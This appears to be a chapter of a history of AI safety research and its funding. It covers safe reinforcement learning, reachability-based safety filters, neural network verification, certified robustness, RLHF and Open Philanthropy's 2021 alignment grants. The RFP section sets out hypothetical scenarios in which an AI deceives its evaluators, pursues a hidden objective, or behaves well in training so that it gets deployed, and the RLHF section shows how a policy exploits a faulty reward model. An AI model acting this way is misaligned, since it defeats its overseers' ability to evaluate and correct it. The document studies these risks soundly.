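Felix Berkenkamp came to safety research from mechanical engineering, in which he earned a master's degree at ETH Zurich in 2015. During his doctorate at ETH, he worked with Andreas Krause and with Angela Schoellig of the University of Toronto. His best-known method dates from 2017. In 2018 he became one of seven doctoral students in the first class of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship.

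The method concerns the *region of attraction*, the states from which a controller can bring a system back to its target. For a pole balanced upright by a motor, the region contains every combination of lean and speed from which the motor can recover. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) showed how to map this region for a fixed controller through experiments that stay inside the region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) also let the controller improve as the system learns, which changes the region.

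They split the motion into a part that the engineer knows and a part that the machine has to learn:

next state = known model(state, action) + unknown error(state, action)

A Gaussian process estimates the error from measurements, with a standard deviation σ that is small near states already tried and large elsewhere. The method assumes that, with a chosen high probability, the true next state is always within βσ of the predicted one, where β makes the interval wide enough.

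Safety then depends on a Lyapunov function v, which has to fall at every step. Since the computer doesn't know the next state exactly, it tests the worst plausible case at each point of a grid:

v(predicted next state) + L·β·σ < v(state) − m

L bounds how fast v changes from one state to another. The margin m covers the gaps between grid points and is larger for a coarser grid.

Suppose v = 1.0 at some state, the predicted next value is 0.8, the uncertainty term L·β·σ is 0.1 and m is 0.05. The worst plausible next value is 0.9, which is below v − m = 0.95, so the state passes. At another state, v = 1.5, the prediction is 1.2 and the uncertainty is 0.3. The worst plausible value is 1.5, which is not below 1.45, so the state fails even though the best guess is that the controller works there. The computer finds the largest c such that every grid point with v up to c passes. All states with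 v ≤ c form the estimated region of attraction.

The machine next chooses an experiment from the pairs of state and action whose worst plausible outcome is still inside the region. It picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, drives to that state, takes the action, measures the result and updates the Gaussian process. If this reduces the uncertainty at the failed state from 0.3 to 0.2, the worst case becomes 1.4 and the state passes. The region grows once the neighbouring states pass too. The current safe controller takes over as a backup at the edge of the region.

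Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no experiment leaves it. They also prove that an idealised version of the method finds, after finitely many measurements, nearly as large a region as it could have with accurate knowledge of how v changes. The version they ran gives up this exploration guarantee to save computation.

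They tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to keep it upright beyond a certain angle. They gave the learner a model with too low a mass and no friction, so the starting controller pushed too gently and could recover only from small disturbances. A small neural network then learned a better controller. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region was much larger and still lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during training.

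The guarantee depends on conditions that an engineer may not be able to meet. The motion must be smooth enough for nearby states to behave alike, the computer must observe the full state, and the statistical model must not be overconfident. The guarantee also requires a Lyapunov function and an initial controller that works near the target. In a 2018 talk, Berkenkamp emphasised that finding the right Lyapunov function is difficult, and presented a neural network designed to learn one. For the pendulum, the researchers set β = 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious. They acknowledge that this gives high confidence at each state separately, but not over all states at once. The grid is also an obstacle for robots with many joints.

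Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 paper lists four sources of funding, none of them an AI safety donor: the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, Canada's science and engineering research council and an Ontario award. It cites *Concrete Problems* to support the statement that safety in reinforcement learning was still largely an open problem, so the AI safety literature had reached this research before AI safety funding did.

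Open Philanthropy chose its fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but it described Berkenkamp's work as research on robots that learn safely within physical constraints. The fellowship paid for more of the research he was already doing, and the 2019 paper on predictive control that acknowledges the fellowship continues that work.

### Teaching a neural network the safe set

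Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley wanted a guarantee against collisions, which stability alone doesn't provide. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) criticised contemporary Gaussian-process methods for checking only local stability and ignoring limits on the state. Berkenkamp and colleagues criticised reachability guarantees for depending on an equation that computers solve only approximately.

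Fisac's framework works with any learning algorithm and overrides it when the vehicle reaches the edge of its safe set or when new measurements cast doubt on the model used to compute that set. The researchers tested the second override by switching on a fan during a quadrotor's flight, a disturbance it had not encountered before. The quadrotor moved away from the disturbed air when the model check was active, but without the check it could hit the ground even under its supposedly safe controller. The researchers still computed the safe set on a grid, using a model with only two state variables.

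Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, replaced the grid with a learned approximation. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but safety depends on the worst moment. A car that stays 50 m from a wall for an hour and then hits it has an excellent average gap. Let h(s) be the margin to failure in state s, negative if the system has failed. The reachability value V, the smallest margin ahead under the best actions, then satisfies

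V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(next state) }

as *CrossSafe* (2026) also writes it.

A learning algorithm can't rely on this equation alone, because it has wrong solutions. If the program starts with V = −100 everywhere and no margin is ever that low, then the right-hand side is also −100 everywhere, and the program never learns anything. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had introduced a discount that leaves only one solution. In the version for reinforcement learning, the update becomes

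V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), max over a of V(next state) }

With γ = 0.9, each round of updates over all states shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, from any starting point. This property, called contraction, lets researchers use Q-learning and other standard algorithms, which learn from observed transitions and don't need the equations of motion.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a car has a margin of 5 m now, but whatever it does, its margin will be −2 m at the next step and stay there. The true value is −2. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 0.05 − 1.98 = −1.93, and with γ = 0.9 it gives −1.3. With γ = 0.5 it gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which wrongly puts the car in the safe set because it is above zero. The errors always overstate safety, so γ has to be close to 1, where learning is slower.

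Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions for small problems, then trained controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) put the practical limit of grid methods at six variables. They also note that the 2019 experiments left out the opponent who picks the worst disturbance. A neural network's estimate of V is not a proof either, and they list checking such estimates among the field's unsolved problems. To handle larger systems, Fisac and colleagues had given up the worst-case opponent and the proof, the two features that made reachability a robust guarantee.

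Public and military agencies had paid for most of the work leading up to this. The 2017 framework paper lists funding from the US National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Air Force, a Spanish foundation and the European Union. The group's reachability tutorial from the same year also lists NASA. Neither lists a philanthropist concerned with AI safety, but Fisac worked with the safety researchers nearby and co-authored the cooperative game paper with Malik.

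### Safety filters in robotics in 2025 and 2026

Work on the method continued after the grants of that period ended. Fisac moved to Princeton, where Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues extended it to robots that must reach a goal as well as avoid failure (*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). By 2023, according to Ganai and colleagues, others had applied related methods to simulated robots with laser sensors and up to 112 state variables.

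In a typical filter, a trained network called a safety critic estimates V for the state that would follow each proposed action. If the estimate is well above zero, the robot carries out the action; otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest estimate. *Latent* safety filters do this for failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, predicts how the list will change, and learns from examples which lists correspond to failure. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy presented the approach in 2025. A follow-up that year added a check for situations unlike the training data, and *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) cites both papers and the 2019 one. *CrossSafe* addresses the problem that a filter trained for one robot body may not suit another.

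These filters partly address the old complaint that constraints only move the specification problem elsewhere, because people can label pictures of spills without defining a spill. But the filters depend on accurate labels, image compression and predictions, and the safe set still doesn't account for kinds of failure missing from the examples.

Other researchers are trying to recover the guarantees that the 2019 method gave up. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) restores the opponent through adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second agent learns to choose the disturbances. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the overestimate of safety caused by discounting. It sets the running cost to zero outside the failure region and below zero inside it, so the doomed car gets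 a negative value for any γ above zero, because its current 5 m margin no longer raises the value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the concern that a learner whose actions are filtered for safety may never find the best way to drive.

Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab gave a live demonstration of car racing assisted by a safety filter at a robotics conference in June 2025. In 2026, a natural language processing conference accepted the lab's work on misalignment in models trained with human feedback. *Human-AI Safety* had already proposed extending safety filters to generative AI.

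Open Philanthropy was also still funding Dragan in February 2025, when it gave $775,000 to her InterACT Laboratory, with further support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university researchers. Its 2017 grant had been for work on badly specified objectives "in robotic systems". Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) describes the laboratory's subject as AI agents that work with, around and in support of people, and doesn't mention robots.

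## 2017 to 2020: proofs about the behaviour of neural networks

Fisac and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the safe set, but gave up the proof that the set was correct. By then, other researchers were trying to prove properties of neural networks themselves. Most worked on image recognition and were worried about *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person may not notice, but enough that the network gives a different answer.

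Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99 per cent confidence. When they change each pixel by at most 0.0078, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network classifies the photograph as a race car, again with more than 99 per cent confidence.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs in 2014. Researchers then trained networks to withstand the known attacks, but others found stronger ones, so passing a test gave little assurance that a network was robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A network still read a handwritten eight correctly after a standard attack of 200 steps, repeated from ten random starting points,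 but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network read it as a two.

Verification researchers were used to flaws that testing misses. The problem also looked like robust control, because the network's answer has to stay the same for every change to the input within a bound, usually written ε. A proof that it does is called *certified robustness*. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), on the cleverhans blog, describes the state of the field at the time: "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test."

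Safety funders were interested for a different reason. Percy Liang, whose Open Philanthropy grant covered attacks on learning systems, thought he could make measurable progress on them. He also thought the general principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though this would be much harder to check. He hoped the work would clarify how ordinary research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, and so attract more researchers. Adversarial examples suited a funder who wanted to build a field, because mainstream researchers already cared about them and anyone could count the errors.

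### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In the most common kind, each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it is not (the unit is off). Once it is fixed which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can check whether a bad output is possible. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

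*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Its algorithm saves time by delaying the decision about whether each unit is on or off. Until then, it tracks the unit's input sum and output value separately and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent.

Their example has one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. The problem is to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

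1. All values start at zero. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the units' outgoing values, so the first unit's outgoing value becomes 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 coming in and 0.5 going out, which is impossible. The algorithm raises the incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit receives −0.5 and passes on 0, as it should.

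All the values now agree, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the algorithm never had to guess which units were on. The ranges also show that the output can't reach 2. The first unit passes on at most 1 and the second never receives anything above 0, so the output can't exceed 1. Reluplex splits the problem and tries "on" and "off" separately only when a unit's values keep needing correction, after five corrections in the experiments.

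Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system that Platzer's group had analysed with KeYmaera. The system's table of advice took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers had tried replacing it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 hidden units. It takes the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side). Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests can't rule out a bad answer between the points tested.

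The team checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 hours and 3 hours |
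| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a mismatch between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. In a test on eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight. Among general-purpose solvers, the commercial solver Gurobi solved three, and two well-known logic solvers solved none.

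These proofs cover whole regions of the sky, far more than a small change to one input. They show that the advice is consistent, but not that a drone following it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the KeYmaera analysis to prove that as well. Their program uses rounded arithmetic, so they don't claim a complete guarantee.

The problem came from aviation, and the paper's acknowledgements include an official of the Federal Aviation Administration who gave comments. The only funder named in the paper is Intel. Researchers are still building on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

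### Certified defences

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, looked for an upper bound on a network's worst-case error, since an attack gives only a lower bound. They needed one that could be computed quickly enough to use during training, because training adjusts the network many thousands of times and a proof that takes hours would be no use.

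Let f be the score of a wrong answer minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds if f rises above zero. For a classifier that just adds up weighted pixels, the worst case is exact:

worst f = f + ε · (sum of the absolute weights)

Suppose an image has two pixels, with weights of 2 and −1, and that f = −0.5 and ε = 0.1. The attacker's best move is to brighten the first pixel and darken the second by 0.1 each. This raises f by 0.3, to −0.2, which is still negative, so every attack of that size fails.

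In a network with a hidden layer, the effective weights change as units switch on and off. Raghunathan and colleagues let every unit be on, off or anything in between, whether or not a real image could produce that combination. The result may therefore overstate the danger but cannot understate it. Finding the worst combination is still too hard, so they replace the problem with a *semidefinite program*, an easier optimisation problem whose answer is never below the true value. Because this program depends on the weights and not on the image, they solve it once for each pair of classes, which takes about eight hours for a trained network. During training, a version that needs less computation gives a valid bound at every step, and training reduces this bound along with the ordinary error.

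They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 hidden units and attacks of size ε = 0.1. The network misread 4.2 per cent of unaltered digits and 16 per cent under a strong attack. The certificate guaranteed that no attack of that size, including any developed later, could raise the error above 35 per cent. The true worst case is therefore somewhere between 16 and 35 per cent, which is a wide gap.

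The certificates worked only for networks trained to have them. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had independently developed a different bound, which guaranteed a maximum error of 26 per cent for a network of the same design trained with it. For Raghunathan and colleagues' network, it guaranteed only that the error would not exceed 99 per cent. Raghunathan and colleagues' bound guaranteed a maximum of 93 per cent for Kolter and Wong's network. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with software, where no method can verify every program but programmers can write programs that are easy to verify. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave a tighter bound that produced meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

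The January paper also mentions an approach from control theory. One can treat a network's layers as steps in time and the values in its units as the state of a dynamical system, then use a Lyapunov function to prove that a disturbed input's path stays near the original input's path. The paper does not try this because such methods worked only for systems with few dimensions.

Liang's is the only group discussed here with clear ties to safety philanthropy. He had grants from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. His doctoral student Aditi Raghunathan joined Open Philanthropy's first class of AI fellows in 2018 to work on making machine learning "provably reliable and fair". The money probably let the group do more of this work. But Kolter and Wong reached a similar result within months, so good researchers were already working on the problem.

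### Interval bound propagation by hand

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind used a much cruder method called interval bound propagation. It replaces each input with a range and computes the resulting range of every unit, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

It answers "cat" if the margin m = h₂ − h₁ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and m is 0.3, so the answer is "cat". Now let an attacker change each input by up to ε:

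| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| m | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

The lowest value of m is the lowest h₂ minus the highest h₁. For ε = 0.05 it is 0.1, which proves that no change of that size can switch the network's classification from cat to dog. For ε = 0.1 it is −0.1, and the proof fails.

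In fact the network is safe there too. Neither sum is ever negative, so m simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which never falls below 0.1. The method fails to prove this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Its worst case would require x₁ to be 0.7 in one unit and 0.5 in the other at the same time. These errors accumulate in a deep network, and most researchers had assumed that the bounds would be too loose to use.

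Gowal and colleagues found that training can fix much of this. They added the worst-case error from the ranges to the ordinary training error, starting with ε at zero and raising it slowly. This produced weights for which the crude bound was nearly exact. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the ranges guaranteed an error of at most 8.21 per cent, and a slow solver that searches for the exact answer could lower that only to 8.05 per cent. The best earlier guarantee was 19.32 per cent. At ε = 0.1, the value Raghunathan and colleagues had used, the guarantee was 2.23 per cent. One pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with two minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

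The method worked less well on larger pictures. Gowal and colleagues trained a network of 8 million parameters on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, to withstand changes of one brightness level in 255. They could guarantee the right answer under such changes for about 6 pictures in 100, which is well above chance, and they knew of no earlier guarantee of this kind on ImageNet. But the network got 84 per cent of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 49 per cent for one trained in the ordinary way.

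### DeepMind's plan in 2019

DeepMind funded this work by employing the researchers itself. Its Robust and Verified Deep Learning team had seven members under Pushmeet Kohli. One was Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, who had also worked on the safety layer for data centres. In March 2019, Kohli and colleagues described the team's programme in a blog post.

They define a bug as any behaviour that breaks the specification, and want each system to have a list of specifications that goes beyond its test set. The list might include resistance to small changes, limits that prevent catastrophic failures, or agreement with the laws of physics. The team would search for violations, train systems to avoid them, and prove that none remained.

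The team's search methods had already found failures outside image recognition. Some agents navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people on average, yet failed completely on certain very simple mazes. Random testing almost never turned up such mazes. These methods found failures in minutes that might otherwise have taken days.

Kohli and colleagues hoped to build public tools, use machine learning to help with verification, and learn specifications from human feedback. They admitted that correct behaviour is "often difficult to precisely state" and that most work so far had concerned small changes to images, which they hoped to go beyond.

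People worried about advanced AI took an interest. The post thanks Jan Leike and Vishal Maini of DeepMind's safety team. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, published a long interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019). The team later verified larger networks. An abstract for a talk at Los Alamos National Laboratory credits several team members and their collaborators at Google and Carnegie Mellon with proofs about networks "previously considered out of reach".

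### What a robustness proof leaves out

Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, defines a network's decision on an input as safe if every other input in a surrounding region of a chosen size gets the same answer. In her slides, she calls this "safety at a point" and presents it as one part of a larger process.

The main objection to this research is that its proofs don't cover the failures to worry about. A proof about one photograph of a wall covers that photograph with a little noise, but not the same wall under snow or a wall with a road painted on it. The proofs are even less able to address a wrong objective. If a machine pursues a goal its makers did not intend, a robustness proof would show only that it keeps pursuing that goal when its camera is slightly noisy.

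The aircraft properties are broader because ACAS Xu has only five inputs and each has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles and distances. Even with faster computers, nobody could write "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a range of pixel values.

Some researchers work around this problem by attaching a second network that generates images. In one benchmark, the generator draws what an aircraft's camera would see from a given position and heading on a taxiway, so the proof can cover a range of positions. The proof covers only images the generator can draw, so it may not hold where real camera images differ, for example in conditions the generator hasn't learned.

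Defenders of the work reply that a later guarantee of any property will need worst-case reasoning. A capable system, or someone attacking it, may find a rare input that testing missed, so researchers need practice at proving statements about *all* inputs. People who later called for "guaranteed safe AI" relied on much the same argument.

Control theory provides some evidence for this reply. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems in which a network defines a safe set, as in Fisac and colleagues' method, and the verifier has to prove that the set is correct throughout a bounded region of states. Another set asks for proof, using a Lyapunov function, that a neural network controller keeps a simplified quadrotor stable. Tools developed for image classifiers can therefore check the learned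 certificates that control engineers need. The examples are tiny, with two to six state variables, and the quadrotor problem uses another small network in place of the real physics. I know of no comparable case for wrong objectives, where the reply still rests on the hope that skills will transfer.

### The competition in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In July 2026 there were eleven teams with 13 tools, and 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Two sets of problems exist mainly to catch bugs in the verifiers.

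The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, combines the main ideas of 2017 and 2018. It calculates bounds through the network using sloping lines, which give tighter bounds than plain ranges, and splits units into on and off cases when the bounds are too loose. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University took second place with vibecheck, which they built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The aircraft networks are still among the problems. Some of those proofs took days in 2017, and the tools now have a limit of 116 seconds for each.

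Accuracy has improved less. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues tested CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and could guarantee the right answer for 32 per cent of the pictures under changes of up to 8 brightness levels in 255. Ladner and colleagues give 35.5 per cent for a current state-of-the-art network, which gets 57 per cent of unaltered pictures right. For changes of 2 levels, the guarantee has risen from 50 to 66 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the winning tool ran out of time on about 5 per cent of the 60,000 questions in that study.

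The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its 18 problems involve changing only a single pixel. A few sets include transformers, the type of network behind language models. One set has two transformer image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which the team that proposed them had shrunk to make verification feasible. Another has image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about two million times as many as the larger of the two transformer classifiers.

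One set of problems concerns language. A separate model turns a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, into 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the sentence as belonging to a given category or not. The verifier proves that the classification stays the same for every point in a box around the numbers for the sentence and its paraphrases. The proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

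The problems in VNN-COMP also concern one network output at a time. Sasaki (2026) contrasts it with a sister competition, ARCH-COMP, in which the network steers a moving system and each output affects the next input. A language model also works in a loop, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

VNN-COMP's organisers describe the field on their website as "AI safety and trustworthiness". Anyone using their tools to check a chatbot for dangerous advice would first have to define such advice as a set of inequalities on the network's outputs. None of the 30 sets of problems includes such a definition.

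## 2020 to 2022: funders turn to large neural networks and language models

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions and write simple programs if the prompt contained a few examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that GPT-3 could do arithmetic once it was large enough, although nobody had explicitly trained it to calculate.

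GPT-3 gave safety researchers a real system general enough to show problems they had previously illustrated with imaginary robots. Its faults were mostly specification faults, in DeepMind's sense of the word. When OpenAI asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity. These requests were a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, but the user wanted an answer.

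### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI's remedy came from earlier work on simulated robots and video games. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others trained agents using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips.

In early 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, were again among the authors. Training had three stages:

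1. *Demonstrations.* About 40 contractors helped to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. *Comparisons.* The new model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many prompts, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score r.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. The algorithm was PPO, one of the two unconstrained baselines in Safety Gym.

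The second stage turns rankings into numbers by assuming that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts about a 73 per cent chance that a contractor will prefer A. If the contractor prefers B, training narrows the gap between the two scores.

In its basic form, the third stage solves this problem:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

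Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model from the first stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting from π₀, and β sets its size. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which constrained policy optimisation also uses to keep each new policy close to the last one.

The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt score 2, but the reward model wrongly gives 12 to a kind of confident nonsense that π₀ produces once in 10,000 answers. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 2, it produces the nonsense about 1.5 per cent of the time, and with β = 1, 69 per cent. The penalty limits how far the model exploits a faulty score but doesn't correct the score. Unlike the cost limit in a constrained Markov decision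 process, it measures distance from an earlier model, not harm.

The method worked well enough that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Safe exploration had little part in this, because a language model can't break anything by trying a bad answer during training, as a robot might by trying a bad action. The answer only goes to a reward model to be scored. The laboratories' main difficulty was now making sure that this score measured what people wanted.

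### The request of October 2021

Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, which *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) dates to 28 October 2021, was about that difficulty. It invited alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems and offered each up to $1 million over up to two years. It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models, which customers could now adapt to their own data for a fee. This helped university groups, which could not train such models themselves, but it also meant that part of a safety grant could go to OpenAI as revenue.

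Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who set out the reasoning, worried that AI systems more capable than people might acquire undesirable objectives and take power in pursuit of them. They assumed that developers would build such systems from large neural networks and might train them with rewards from human evaluators. They described four ways in which this could fail. The examples here imagine a system that writes software for a bank:

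- *Inadequate human feedback*: the software is too complicated for the evaluators to check, so they reward code with serious faults.
- *Deceiving human evaluators*: the system has learned an undesirable objective and knows what the evaluators look for, so it writes code that looks good to them and has consequences they don't want.
- *Competent misgeneralization*: the system behaves well in training, but in an unfamiliar situation it keeps its skills and pursues the wrong objective.
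- *Deceptive misgeneralization*: the system behaves well throughout training because this makes deployment more likely, then pursues its real objective at the bank.

Proposals had to fit one of four research directions:

- *Measuring and forecasting risks*, such as reward hacking and unexpected new abilities, and how they change as systems improve.
- *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, so that people can give good rewards on tasks that are too hard or slow for them to judge unaided.
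- *Interpretability*, meaning the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, partly to find failures that nobody anticipated.
- *Truthful and honest AI*, meaning systems that avoid saying false things and accurately report what they believe.

The directions do not include safe exploration, robust control or formal verification. The request gives no reason for these omissions, but the failure scenarios suggest a different reason for each.

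Safe exploration limits accidents while a system is learning, but the system in the fourth scenario has no accidents during training, so a benchmark that counts them would rate it as safe. Robust control keeps a system working when conditions change. The system in the third scenario already copes with the change, and its wrong objective is dangerous because the system is competent. Leike and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2017, when they gave specification priority over robustness.

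Formal verification fits the scenarios better. A proof covers every input, including the ones on which a deceptive system would start to misbehave, and the request was for ways to be "highly certain" that a system has desirable objectives. But in 2021 verifiers could handle only small networks, and nobody could write "undesirable objective" as a formula. The funder seems to have left verification out because it judged that it was not feasible yet. Interpretability was the direction that offered a way to look inside a large network without a formal specification.

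Jacob Steinhardt's work spanned this change. He co-wrote the 2018 papers on certified defences, received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2019, and later helped write the request's direction on measuring risks.

The request was also stricter than the Future of Life Institute's call in 2015, which had accepted near-term work as a first step towards long-term solutions. Applicants had to explain how their results would help avoid one of the failures or otherwise reduce the chance of people losing control, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically. Grantees had to report every six months. These rules made it harder to relabel an existing project, though language researchers could still relabel theirs more easily than roboticists could.

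### Who received the money

The published total has risen twice. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) first gave it as $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy revised this to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and Good Ventures' page of the same name gives $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025. The recipients in the latest version are:

| Direction | Recipients | Number |
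|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | Blei, Clark, Hadfield-Menell, Hashimoto, He, Klein, Krueger, Raffel | 8 |
| Enhancing human feedback | Artzi, Bowman, Durrett, Fekri, Iyyer, Kang, Veitch | 7 |
| Interpretability | Bau, Belilovsky, Belinkov, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | McAllester, Wellman | 2 |
| Other | Finn | 1 |

The first version also named four people without an institution, and the later versions omit all four. If nobody else received money, the average was between about $590,000 and $690,000, depending on whether the total still includes money for those four. The 2015 research projects averaged around $150,000.

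Chelsea Finn of Stanford was the only one of the 24 whose main field was robotics. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, she had worked with Levine and Abbeel on robots that learn from camera images. A looser count would add Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the off-switch paper, who had worked on robot planning, and David McAllester, who had written a program for checking mathematical proofs in the 1980s. None of the 24 was mainly a control theorist or known for verifying neural networks.

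Finn has a robotics background, but her award is listed under "Other" without a description, so it may not have funded robotics. Hadfield-Menell's award was for work on truthful and honest AI. Many of the other recipients worked on natural language processing, a field the safety funders had given little money before.

### The fellowship classes

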